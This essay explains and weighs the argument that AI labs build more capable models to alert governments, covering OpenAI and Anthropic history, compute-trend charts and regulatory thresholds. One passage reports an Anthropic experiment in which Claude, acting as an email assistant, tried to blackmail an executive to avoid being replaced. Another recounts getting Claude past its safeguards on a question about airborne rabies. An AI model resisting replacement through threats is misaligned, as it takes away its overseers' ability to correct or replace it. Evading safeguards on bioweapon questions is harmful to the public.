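# Building more capable AI models to alert policymakers

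## What is the argument for building stronger AI to alert governments?

One of the less familiar reasons AI companies give for building models more powerful than any that exist is that doing so could alert governments. The argument is that officials seldom prepare for a technology they know only from forecasts, so a developer who worries about the dangers of AI can do some good by building a powerful system early and letting officials see what it does. If officials then start work on laws, testing bodies and defences sooner than they otherwise would, society will be better prepared for later, more dangerous systems.

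The argument is awkward because it implies that people who fear a technology should advance it. Whether that makes sense depends on how governments learn, how quickly rival developers catch up, and how much a new model speeds up everyone else.

### Terms and people

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached at a given time. Because that level keeps rising, a frontier model of one year is ordinary the next. Sexton (2026) counted seven in May 2026, each from a different company, in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists several competing definitions, some based on dangerous capabilities and some on computation, along with the view that the term is hype.

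Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Legislators use it as a rough proxy for capability. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations, and laws in California and New York set one of 10^26. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, at about 10^17 operations and the largest training runs of 2026 at an estimated 3×10^26, about three billion times as many.

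Scaling means making a model more capable by training it with more computation, more data and more parameters (its adjustable numbers). Researchers have found regularities, known as scaling laws, that predict how a model's performance improves as these inputs grow. These laws give developers grounds to expect large gains before they have a model that demonstrates them.

A capability demonstration fills that gap. This means any way of showing an audience what an AI system can do, whether by a public release, a private showing or a published test.

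Two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, come up often in this debate. OpenAI, whose chief executive is Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, earlier helped lead OpenAI's work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, two forerunners of ChatGPT. Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, was OpenAI's policy director, then ran policy at Anthropic, and now heads what the company calls Public Benefit. He also writes a long-running newsletter, Import AI.

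### The four premises

Step by step, the argument goes like this:

1. Governments discount abstract warnings about AI.
2. A working system persuades officials where a forecast does not.
3. A developer that reaches a capability first can show it to officials before the capability is widespread.
4. The time that officials gain for preparation exceeds the time they lose because the new model sped AI up.

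A worried developer needs all four to be true. For instance, if governments already listen to forecasts, there is no need to build anything, and if rivals catch up within days, the demonstration comes too late to be a warning.

In *Eschatological AI Policy Is Very Difficult* (2025), Clark describes how warnings about AI come to be discounted from an official's point of view. Clark imagines a senior policymaker who is already dealing with a land war in Europe, a threat of inflation, and seventeen groups planning attacks on the public when an earnest young person with a PhD says that something like a god is two years away. If the policymaker looks into it, some experts call the technology empty hype, some want government to leave it alone, and others expect it to kill everyone. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei recalls the same years from the perspective of those giving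 the warnings. To people who looked only at what AI could do at the time, it resembled "the latest consumer app or cryptocurrency", and few policymakers saw a case for more than laissez-faire.

Both men were giving the warnings, so this is testimony from one side. A record of officials who received a specific forecast but acted only once a system existed would be stronger evidence for the premise. A government that acted on a chart, an expert report or a theoretical argument would be evidence against it.

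In Clark's account, workload and political opposition do much to hold the imagined official back. Export controls anger a large industry, and a new institute takes staff from other work. A demonstration of a striking model may convince officials who doubt the risks, but it doesn't reduce their workload. Waiting can also be reasonable. Amodei concedes that rules written in 2023 or 2024, before the risks had a clear shape, could have imposed pointless compliance and missed the real dangers. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a survey of the science by a large group of experts, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma", according to Government Transformation's *AI Safety Report warns governments risk falling behind accelerating capabilities*.

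Amodei thinks 2026 showed that a working system is better at alerting governments. In his account, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with exceptional cybersecurity abilities, made the evidence of AI's power and risks "undeniable". The head of the French think tank CeSIA, who discussed Mythos with ministers' staff, reports a more modest effect in *The current bottleneck is political will* (2026). The model helped raise concern about cyber risk, but the concern didn't extend to other risks, and even on cyber the response was sometimes "isn't it just hype?"

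These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A demonstration is good evidence for what it shows. When a model breaks into computers, officials learn a lot about computer security, but connecting this to whether AI might escape human control requires several more steps of reasoning, which a busy official may not take. The useful test is whether officials who had already heard the forecast changed a position after seeing the system, and whether that change concerned the risk the demonstrator had in mind.

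The argument is weaker if governments would react to a more capable model with indifference or enthusiasm rather than alarm. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, sets out conditions that an alarming event must meet before it produces restraint. Among other things, it must make a strong impression, happen suddenly, surprise its audience, be plainly the work of AI, and provoke hostility to further AI development. A deliberate demonstration would plainly be the work of AI, but it might not provoke hostility, because a model impressive enough to frighten a defence ministry is also one that the ministry may want. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further and calls it "a fantasy" that a large enough shock would suddenly make the world function properly.

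The premise about getting there first depends on lead time, the interval between one developer reaching a capability and others reaching it. The premise holds if officials can act in six months and rivals need a year or more to match a new capability. It fails if rivals match the capability within weeks, or if a thief copies the model. Clark said in April 2026 that Mythos would not be the last system of its strength, according to Washington Technology's *World needs to ‘get ready’ for more powerful AI, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026). By mid-May, according to Sexton, both Anthropic and OpenAI were limiting access to their latest models because of their power in cyber offence and defence. That suggests a short lead over the nearest competitor. The lead over everyone else, which matters more for misuse, may have been longer. Amodei reckons that Congress can take several years to act, so a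 lead of a few months leaves time for an executive order or a campaign to patch software, but very little for a statute.

The remaining premise is that a demonstration gains more time for preparation than it loses through acceleration, meaning the earlier arrival of more powerful AI. If a demonstration gets a government started two years sooner and brings dangerous systems one year nearer, the government gains a year overall. If those figures are reversed, it loses a year. This premise is the hardest to test because both figures depend on what would have happened without the demonstration. Rivals changing their plans or investors putting in money because of the new model would be evidence of time lost, while a government measure that began with the demonstration and later proved useful would be evidence of time gained.

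Alerting a government helps only if it responds usefully. Anton Leicht's *Against Wake-Up Calls* gives the example of France's border fortifications, which German motorised forces bypassed through the Ardennes in 1940. France had responded to a strong warning with an outdated defence. A government that reacts to a powerful model by preparing for the wrong danger likewise gains nothing from the extra time.

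### Building, showing and releasing

Building a model, showing it to officials and releasing it are separate acts, and arguments about using stronger AI to alert governments go wrong most often when people treat them as one. A developer can build a model without showing or releasing it. Building the model creates a capability inside a single company. Showing it to officials lets a small audience learn of that capability. Releasing it makes the capability available to customers, rivals and anyone who wants to misuse it.

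Anthropic trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it to the public, according to its *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that the company delayed release by roughly six months, partly because it was unsure that it wanted to "kick off a race". In April 2026, Anthropic decided against a public release of Mythos but briefed the Trump administration on the model, as *Anthropic Briefs Trump Administration on Powerful Mythos AI Model* recounts. A staged release is a middle option between a closed model and an open one, in which a developer publishes smaller versions first to leave time to study their effects. OpenAI's GPT-2 was the first well-known case.

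Developers now also routinely show models to governments or outside evaluators for testing before general release. Clark (2025) told a House committee in written testimony that Anthropic's voluntary August 2024 agreement with NIST, the US standards institute, gave policymakers "early visibility" into new models, while Anthropic kept full control over whether and when to release them. Anthropic also submits its systems to the UK's AI Security Institute before deployment.

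The argument only requires building the system and showing it to officials. Justifying a public release requires the further claim that officials respond more to a frightened public than to a briefing. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* comes close to that claim. It presents the next public scare as a welcome opportunity for people worried about AI, and uses the early behaviour of Microsoft's Bing Chat as its example. The advantage of release over a briefing is that officials, journalists and sceptical academics can try the system for themselves instead of trusting a company with something to sell, but the drawback is that everyone else can use it too.

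A "private" demonstration can be partly public even when the model is withheld. Anthropic withheld Mythos but announced it publicly, and competitors can learn from an announcement alone that such a model is possible. Any estimate of how much a private demonstration accelerates AI development should account for what became public.

Demonstrating a danger does not always require building a stronger model. Clark (2025), in *What if the timelines are correct?*, considered demonstrating specific misuses of AI to "break through" to policymakers, which somebody could do with an existing model. Clark listed this among the actions a person might regret if powerful AI took longer to arrive than expected. If the predicted misuse never happened, the person who gave the warning would look alarmist, and policymakers would take the next warning less seriously. The demonstration might also give somebody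 the idea of misusing AI in that way. A demonstration with a stronger model carries both risks, and building the model may also speed up AI development.

### Other reasons for building the same models

Frontier developers that want to alert governments usually have other reasons for building stronger models too. These other reasons are worth considering separately, because each can justify building a model even if demonstrations have no effect on officials.

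The best-developed argument for building stronger models is that safety research needs them. Anthropic argues that many serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. OpenAI, in a 2023 statement of its plans, likewise credited its best safety work to its most capable models. Researchers need access to the models for this work, but they don't need to show them to policymakers. The argument still partly overlaps with the case for alerting governments. Anthropic also cites the need for "compelling evidence" if large models turn out to be very dangerous, and it expected to get such evidence only by using large models. If safety proved unattainable, Anthropic wrote, its role would be to "sound the alarm" to the world's institutions. But that alarm would rest on evidence that safety techniques fail, which a demonstration of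 capability alone does not provide.

Another argument is that someone else would build the models anyway. Anthropic has called its position a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier, in a passage that the forum commenter kouteiheika quoted in December 2025. This reasoning doesn't involve governments, but it matters when weighing the case for alerting them, because the more certain it is that a rival would have built the same model a month later, the less acceleration the first developer causes. Andy Matuschak, in published notes on Anthropic's *Core views*, complained that the company had not discussed how its actions would affect other labs, or the strong incentives to accelerate that its founders, funders and staff would face.

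The wish for gradual progress is the motive most easily mistaken for the wish to raise an alarm, because its defenders also talk about policymakers. OpenAI wrote that a gradual transition gives "people, policymakers, and institutions time" to understand what is happening and put regulation in place. A related worry is hardware overhang, a stock of unused computing capacity that would allow a sudden jump in capability once someone used it. If developers stopped training larger models while chip factories kept running, the eventual jump could be bigger than any of the steps they had skipped. Steady scaling avoids that jump by making each model slightly better than the last, which gives society time to adapt but tends not to produce the startling improvement needed to alarm a government. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* uses the term "frog boiling" for what happens to an audience that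 gets used to each step.

Finally, the models earn money. Amodei said that holding back the first Claude had "real commercial consequences", and accepting such a loss is some evidence that sales are not a company's only aim. But restraint can also be good advertising, because calling a product too powerful to sell makes it sound impressive. Officials have noticed this, and the head of CeSIA reports having to grant in every meeting after Mythos that Anthropic "is very good at marketing" before insisting that the underlying trend was real.

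## Who gave this as a reason for scaling, and how strong is the record?

Nobody at a leading AI company seems to have said, before training a larger model, that its main purpose was to alert governments. People at those companies have given related reasons, mostly for releasing models gradually or demonstrating models they already had. The clearest statements date from 2025 and 2026, years after OpenAI decided to train GPT-2 and GPT-3. People explaining a decision that long afterwards know how it turned out, so statements made at the time deserve more weight.

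### OpenAI before ChatGPT

In April 2018, before it had built any of the models that made it famous, OpenAI published a Charter describing how it would go about building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI justified building powerful models by saying that it had to be at the cutting edge of capabilities to address AGI's impact on society effectively, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

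But OpenAI didn't explain why advocacy would fall short. It may have meant that governments ignore advocates who have nothing to show them, or equally that only a leading developer gets to make the decisions that matter. The second reading fits the rest of the Charter better. OpenAI promised to use any influence over AGI's deployment for everyone's benefit, and to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It also expected to publish less of its research as safety and security concerns grew, which would be odd if its aim was to show the world what was coming.

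Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, presented the Charter to Congress that month. In written testimony to a House committee, Clark (2018) asked for better channels between policymakers and researchers, support for universities, and measurement of AI's progress and capabilities. Measurement shows officials that progress, but it can be done on existing models, so it gives no reason to train a bigger one.

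*Empire of AI*, a 2025 book by the journalist Karen Hao, gives the fullest account of the decisions to train GPT-2 and GPT-3. According to Hao, Dario Amodei's interest in larger language models grew out of safety research. One of his teams had been training AI systems on human feedback, starting with a simulated figure that learned to do backflips. Amodei wanted to try the method on something less trivial, and told Hao in 2019 that this required a language model strong enough to hold a meaningful conversation about human values. The remark is especially strong evidence because Amodei made it at the time, and it concerns research rather than government.

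OpenAI had warned that people might misuse GPT-2, and GPT-3, a much larger model, could make the danger worse. Hao reports that Amodei nevertheless wanted OpenAI to scale up as fast as possible but not release the result immediately, and that Altman agreed. According to Hao, the aim was to get far enough ahead that OpenAI could hold a model back and work on its safety before a less careful rival had anything similar. Enlarging GPT-2 modestly would have given it only a small lead, so Amodei wanted to use all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, when researchers considered a few dozen chips large-scale. Some colleagues argued that scaling in smaller steps would be more measured and predictable.

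According to Hao, other leaders backed the plan for different reasons: Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, wanted to test a hypothesis about scaling, Greg Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Altman wanted to make the most ambitious attempt possible. Hao does not list alerting officials among the motives.

Lead time is one of the things the argument requires, so it would have been useful to somebody who did want to warn governments. But a company that keeps a model to itself warns nobody unless it briefs officials about the model, and Hao describes no such plan in the debate over GPT-3. Hao's chapter *Gods and Demons* (2025) sums up Amodei's general view as accelerating AI development "while throttling AI adoption". Someone with that view might still show a model to a few officials in private, but would have little reason to release it publicly to alarm them.

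Hao had unusual access to OpenAI. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI* says Hao began covering AI in 2018, was one of the few journalists to get inside the company, and interviewed its leaders and scientists. Still, the account of the GPT-3 debate is second-hand, it appeared about five years after the model did, and Hao is a severe critic of OpenAI. A memo from 2019 would be better evidence. The closest to a first-hand check is Anthropic's 2023 account of its founders' earlier work, in which Anthropic wrote that their research on scaling laws partly justified the effort to train GPT-3. This is consistent with Hao's version and also doesn't mention governments.

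OpenAI's public explanation for GPT-2, including Clark's remarks on the day of the release, was about how to publish a model it had already trained. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, OpenAI later described its decision to withhold the full GPT-2 as "outsized caution" from a time when it expected AGI to arrive in a single leap. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, objected that the staged release already reflected the gradual approach the company now claimed to have learned. Since OpenAI and a former senior employee disagree about the reasoning behind a decision the company explained publicly at the time, we can't be very confident about the reasoning behind one it debated in private.

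### Two statements from early 2023

In February 2023, about three months after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI published Altman's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the best-known case for letting policymakers see AI develop in steps. Altman wrote that a gradual transition gives people time to understand AI, "personally experience the benefits and downsides" of the systems, adapt the economy, and put regulation in place. Altman added that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, which made it hard to plan in a vacuum. This comes close to the premise that officials learn more from a working system than from a forecast.

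The passage reached at least some people in government. That October, slides on the US Department of Energy (2023) website reproduced it almost word for word.

In the passage, Altman defends deploying each new system instead of saving everything for a single dramatic arrival. Altman doesn't argue there for building the systems, since the passage begins with "as we create successively more powerful systems" and so takes it for granted that OpenAI would build them. Altman did also argue for reaching AGI sooner, but because of coordination and hardware overhang. Many at OpenAI thought an early and slow transition was safest because there would be fewer projects to coordinate and less idle computing capacity. To keep governments informed, Altman proposed that major governments should have insight into training runs above a certain scale, which doesn't depend on releasing the models.

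Altman also didn't want deployment to frighten anyone. OpenAI expected wider use of AI to be good on the whole and wanted to promote it. An official who followed this advice would get used to AI by using it, which is a kind of preparation but very different from being alarmed.

Anthropic published its *Core views on AI safety* a month later, in early 2023. The company's motto, "show, don't tell", appears near the top, to explain why Anthropic had been releasing safety research instead of writing about its strategy. Anthropic also treated capability demonstrations as a risk. It said it generally did not publish work that makes models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress, and that it aimed to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities" even when it published nothing.

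Anthropic planned to gather evidence of danger from large models and to sound the alarm if safety proved unattainable. That plan is still the strongest support in any document of the period for the idea of building models to warn policymakers. But gathering that evidence was only one of four reasons Anthropic gave for doing safety research on frontier models, and the other three were about making the research work.

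When a reader of the online version asked why the document hardly mentioned policy, Clark, by then at Anthropic, replied that it was already long and that he couldn't fit policy in without it feeling "inelegant / orthogonal". His reply suggests that alerting governments was not central to the company's reasons for building large models, since he was its head of policy and the document was about those reasons.

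The rest of the reply is the best early first-hand account of somebody using a model to get through to politicians. Clark wrote that the policy team tried to educate policymakers about scaling trends and their relation to safety, and that he had demonstrated Claude to the Congressional AI Caucus, a group of members of Congress interested in AI. He also broke the system whenever he demonstrated it. This time, as he recalled, he got Claude to play along with a question about how to make rabies airborne, to illustrate how loose the safeguards on such models were. So by 2023 a lab was deliberately showing officials a dangerous capability. But it had trained the model for other reasons, and Clark chiefly showed that the safeguards failed, which depends more on weak safeguards than on a record-breaking model.

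### Clearer statements, later

Sutskever gave the most explicit version of the argument in November 2025. He had left OpenAI and was running Safe Superintelligence, which originally planned to release nothing until it had built a superintelligence. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had become less sure of that plan. He said that people can read an essay about what AI will do and find it interesting, but that seeing an AI do those things is "incomparable". He argued that future systems are hard to imagine, even for most people who work on AI, so "you've got to be showing the thing". He predicted that as AI became more visibly powerful, governments and the public would want to do something about it, and rival companies would grow more paranoid and start to cooperate on safety.

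Sutskever had helped lead the scaling of language models at OpenAI, but his own account suggests that this was not a reason for building GPT-3. He presented it as a change of mind over the past year, and hedged about whether it would alter his company's plans. He was weighing whether to release systems along the way or keep them in the laboratory until the end, and the company would go on building them in either case.

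Amodei's statements from the same period are about speaking up. In Big Technology's 2025 profile, *The Making of Dario Amodei*, he said that as more powerful systems came closer he had wanted to make his points "more forcefully, more publicly". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, he criticised people who had called for extreme action on AI in 2023 and 2024 without the evidence to justify it, and said that a backlash had been inevitable. Someone who believes this will want strong evidence before asking governments for much, and new models are one source of it.

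The one case in which someone at a lab said outright that the work was meant for policymakers concerns a 2025 Anthropic experiment. Claude, acting as an email assistant at a fictional company, tried to blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. A member of the alignment-science team later told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the purpose was to have "something to describe to policymakers", with results visceral enough to make the risk real to people who had never thought about it. Willison (2026) reproduced the remark on his blog. The speaker is unnamed and was looking back, but stated the motive plainly. The remark explains why Anthropic ran an experiment on a model it had already trained, not why it trained the model.

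Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* is the fullest account of how policymakers' years of disbelief felt to someone inside a lab. He compares people like himself to the two hobbits in *The Lord of the Rings* who try to rouse Treebeard, a wise but very slow tree, before an army cuts down his forest. Because most policymakers were unpersuaded, safety advocates settled for measures that would help governments react quickly later, such as transparency laws, chip export controls and data on jobs. Amodei says these were not enough but "felt like all that was possible". He thinks Mythos now "proves beyond doubt" that AI models are tools of national and global strategic consequence, so he wants mandatory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous releases.

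Under the earlier strategy, transparency was supposed to reveal risks as they appeared so that legislators could write rules to fit them. That only works if somebody keeps building stronger models until the risks appear. But Amodei presents this strategy as the best response to a bad situation. He describes how Mythos affected the debate and never says that Anthropic trained it for that purpose.

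In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains why Anthropic builds powerful AI with reasons other than alerting policymakers. He argues that not building it would deprive humanity of the benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. Anthropic's "middle way" was to show rival companies that a company could build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that they would compete on safety. He mentions that Anthropic also informed the public and advocated regulation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he recalls asking himself years earlier whether to work on AI at all. He says part of the answer was that the size of the risks depends on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it.

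### Is it a justification after the fact?

Critics of the labs, including some of the sharpest from the AI safety movement itself, suspect that companies use safety arguments of this kind to justify decisions they made for other reasons. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, amid talk of a $30 trillion market. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry police itself. In the case of alerting governments, the suspicion is that labs scaled for money, research or prestige, and only later realized they could cite officials' worry as a respectable reason.

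The dates give this some support. The explicit statements come late, and the early documents either don't mention the motive or are ambiguous about it where one would expect to find it.

There is a decent reply to the charge of false motives. Parts of the argument are older than the models that seemed to vindicate it. OpenAI connected technical leadership with influence over policy in 2018, and Altman's passage on gradual transition came three years before Mythos. Brundage's objection about GPT-2 shows that a company can also understate its earlier reasoning. The charge also requires someone to have claimed the motive, and neither Sutskever nor Amodei says that he trained a model in order to alarm governments. Defenders might add that a lab with such a plan would have had good reason to keep quiet about it, since few officials like to hear that someone is building something to frighten them.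 That may be so, but we would see the same lack of evidence if there had never been a plan.

On the present record, alerting governments was a reason for choices about how to release, test or talk about models, and at most a minor reason for training them. The evidence is strongest for Anthropic, which put a conditional version of the motive in writing in 2023, and weakest for GPT-3, where it rests mainly on one journalist's reconstruction of a private debate. A planning document that predated a training run and named officials as the intended audience would change this assessment.

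## What did charts of growing computing power tell policymakers?

In May 2018, nine months before GPT-2, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI tried to alert people to the pace of AI with a chart instead of a model. They estimated the training compute behind the field's best-known results, found that the compute used in the largest runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, and advised readers to prepare. If a chart like that can prompt governments to act, nobody needs to build a more capable model for that purpose.

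### How Amodei and Hernandez built the chart

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), by Amodei and Hernandez, charts fifteen systems, chosen because their training runs were relatively well known, used a lot of computation for their time, and were documented well enough to estimate how much. The earliest was AlexNet, from 2012, and the latest were AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, the board-game systems that DeepMind announced in late 2017.

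"AI and Compute" measured training in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or about 10^20 operations in all. When a paper described its model fully, "AI and Compute" counted the operations directly. It multiplied the number of additions and multiplications needed to process one training example by the number of examples and the number of passes through the data, then tripled the result to cover the learning step as well as the prediction. When a paper gave less detail, "AI and Compute" multiplied the number of chips by their top speed and the days of training, then assumed that the chips did useful work about a third of the time.

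Both methods work for AlexNet. Its creators trained it on two gaming graphics cards for five to six days, which gives 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, while the direct count gives 0.0054. Amodei and Hernandez aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three. That is good enough on a trend this steep, because a threefold error moves a point by about five months.

The headline figures are consistent. A 300,000-fold rise is about 18.2 doublings, which at 3.4 months each take about 62 months, or slightly over five years. That is roughly the time between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI calculated that Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing power doubles every two years, would have produced only a sevenfold rise. Better chips explained part of the difference, but most of it came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them.

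In a later addendum, OpenAI extended the data back to 1959 and found that training compute had roughly followed Moore's law until 2012. The line then bends sharply upwards, which makes the chart striking to someone who knows nothing about neural networks.

OpenAI concluded that, while the trend lasted, it was "worth preparing for the implications of systems far outside today's capabilities". It called for work on safety and malicious use to start immediately, and urged policymakers to act early. Its specific request to governments in the addendum was much milder. It asked them to increase funding for academic research, because some kinds of AI work were getting expensive.

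Hernandez explained the purpose two years later in an interview, *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). Politicians and researchers were trying to decide how much attention AI deserved. He thought people who discussed what AI might do and people who discussed what it could already do were talking past each other, and that a non-expert had little hope of judging between them. He wanted to "ground the conversation in some measurements and evidence", and a measured trend gave both groups something to start from.

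He was much less sure what the trend implied. He called it a modest reason to expect faster progress, said that much depended on what a person already believed, and admitted that it was "not really clear" where the measurement belonged in an argument about transformative AI. The clear lesson he drew for government was that universities needed large amounts of computing power. "I want academics to have particle accelerators too," he said. Buying computers for universities may well be sensible, but it would do little to address the dangers of AI.

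### Was the trend a reason to worry?

Within a year, two researchers had used the same data to argue that the trend would soon end or that it was a sign of slower progress.

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, asked how long anyone could afford to keep increasing the computing power used in the largest AI experiments at the current rate. Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million. Experiments were growing far faster than chips were getting cheaper, so the cost of the largest one was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. At that rate, a technology company prepared to spend $20 billion on a single experiment would reach its limit in about four years. The US government would reach its limit in five or six years if it spent 1% of GDP, as it had on the Manhattan Project. Specialised chips that made computation a thousand times cheaper would add only three or four years,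 so Carey concluded that the trend could last at most another decade. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had just told a House committee to expect the trend to continue for five more years, which Carey considered a bold prediction.

Carey's conclusion was still partly worrying. If the trend continued for just 3.5 more years, the largest experiment would use more computation than the median estimate for simulating a human brain from birth to age eighteen. Nobody knew whether that milestone mattered for AI, but a government that took it seriously would have had little time to respond.

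In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, Garfinkel questioned whether more computation implies more capable systems. If observers already know how good AI systems are, and then learn that developers used far more computation to build them than anyone had realised, they should conclude that each unit of computation improves the systems less than they had thought. And if growth in computation must soon slow, progress should slow with it. Garfinkel pointed out that people usually read such trends this way in other fields. When drug companies spend exponentially more on research but keep producing new drugs at the same slow rate, people don't take the spending as a sign that many more drugs are coming.

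The most pessimistic estimates came in January 2022 from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that advises policymakers. In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) used Google's cloud rates to calculate what the largest training run would cost if the trend continued. It would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson by May 2023 and more than annual US GDP by June 2026. Halving the price of computation every two years would delay the second date by less than a year. They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years and might have broken already, since GPT-3 had used about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, compared with 20,000 on the trend line. They advised policymakers to prioritize attracting and training researchers over outspending rivals on computing power.

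The critics were right about the trend line. It projected that by the end of 2021 a model would be trained with just over a million petaflop/s-days of computing, or close to 10^26 operations. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used an estimated 2×10^25 operations, less than a quarter as many (Scharre, 2024, *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*).

But the slowdown was mild. According to *Trends in AI*, which the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. It has doubled every 5.2 months and risen about 10,000-fold in total. Training costs are climbing 3.5-fold a year. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5×10^26 operations.

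Progress has not been underwhelming either. On Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Garfinkel's logic was sound, but it left out the possibility that developers would find new ways to turn computation into ability. Lohn and Musser did expect better algorithms to help and computation to keep growing at a slower rate. Still, an official who read their brief in early 2022, ten months before ChatGPT appeared, could reasonably have decided that bigger models were about to matter less.

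Charts of computing power have a weakness as warnings because they measure an input to AI. An official who wants to know what AI will be able to do with the growth Amodei and Hernandez measured has to ask experts, who in this case disagreed. With a working model, officials can see the abilities it already has without relying on experts' predictions.

### From trend lines to legal thresholds

Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* in March 2024 to show policymakers the trends in computing power used to train AI models. It reviews Amodei and Hernandez, Carey, and Lohn and Musser, along with a 2022 study of 98 models in which Jaime Sevilla and colleagues found that training computation was doubling about every six months. Projecting from newer data, Scharre estimated that by the late 2020s or early 2030s developers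 could be training models with 1,000 times the computation used for GPT-4, and that better algorithms could make the effective increase a million-fold.

Scharre drew a more urgent conclusion than Lohn and Musser had. He argued that companies could pay for that growth by themselves, and that the cost of matching any given level of capability would fall about a thousandfold within five years, so dangerous abilities would spread quickly. Governments should therefore build a regulatory framework before concrete harms appeared, since waiting for them would "almost certainly" mean acting too late. This argument for early warning rested entirely on trend lines, although GPT-4 was already on sale and made them easier to believe.

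A month earlier, nineteen researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes had proposed computing power as a tool of regulation. The lead author, Girish Sastry, had also worked on *AI and compute*. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that governments could keep track of computation for four reasons:

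- Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so they are hard to hide.
- Chips are physical objects, and a government can stop someone from getting them.
- Anyone can measure and report a quantity of computation.
- Very few companies can make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them.

The authors disagreed among themselves about which controls were desirable. They also warned that a small, specialised model could be dangerous yet use too little computation for such controls to catch it.

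In October 2023, the Biden administration's executive order on AI required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Scharre, officials chose that number because it was more than any publicly known model had used, and about five times the estimate for GPT-4. They had no evidence that models became dangerous in any particular way at that point. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, but the California and New York laws use the same number.

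The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", and requires its developer to assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, GPT-4 was the first model above this threshold, and by 2025 there were more than thirty.

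Work like *AI and compute* gave officials a unit of measurement and the idea that training compute was worth measuring, but it doesn't seem to have prompted these laws. The executive order came five years after the chart and seven months after GPT-4, and officials set its threshold by looking at GPT-4.

The US restriction on selling advanced chips to China is the better example of a government acting on computing power alone. It began in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. Caputo describes its aim as keeping the chips needed for massive training runs away from American adversaries. Officials evidently believed by then that computing power mattered, but they saw this mainly as a reason to stay ahead of a rival, and the rules did nothing to make American models safer.

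Caputo argued in 2025 that nearly every major law on frontier AI assumed that capability came from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous collection of text. Companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large pretraining runs, and some researchers thought that good text was running out. Meanwhile, developers were getting large gains from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and so use much of their computation after training. A regulator who applies a threshold only to pretraining computation could miss a dangerous reasoning model. Caputo recommended more transparency and closer attention to other inputs, including data, new algorithms and the computation that models use when they run.

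Any limits on pretraining have not stopped training compute from growing. But the jump in Epoch AI's index after September 2024 supports Caputo's narrower point that the number of operations used in training is a worse guide to capability than it used to be. Better algorithms also make the legal thresholds less effective. Scharre projected that by 2028 a model trained with 10^24 operations would perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26, and would fall far below both thresholds.

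### METR's time-horizon chart

People now share a chart of what AI models can do, as they once shared the one in *AI and compute*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in March 2025. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software. They gave the same tasks to AI models and worked out how each model's success rate fell as the tasks got longer for humans. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it is expected to complete in 50% of attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80% horizon, for readers who want to know what models can do more reliably.

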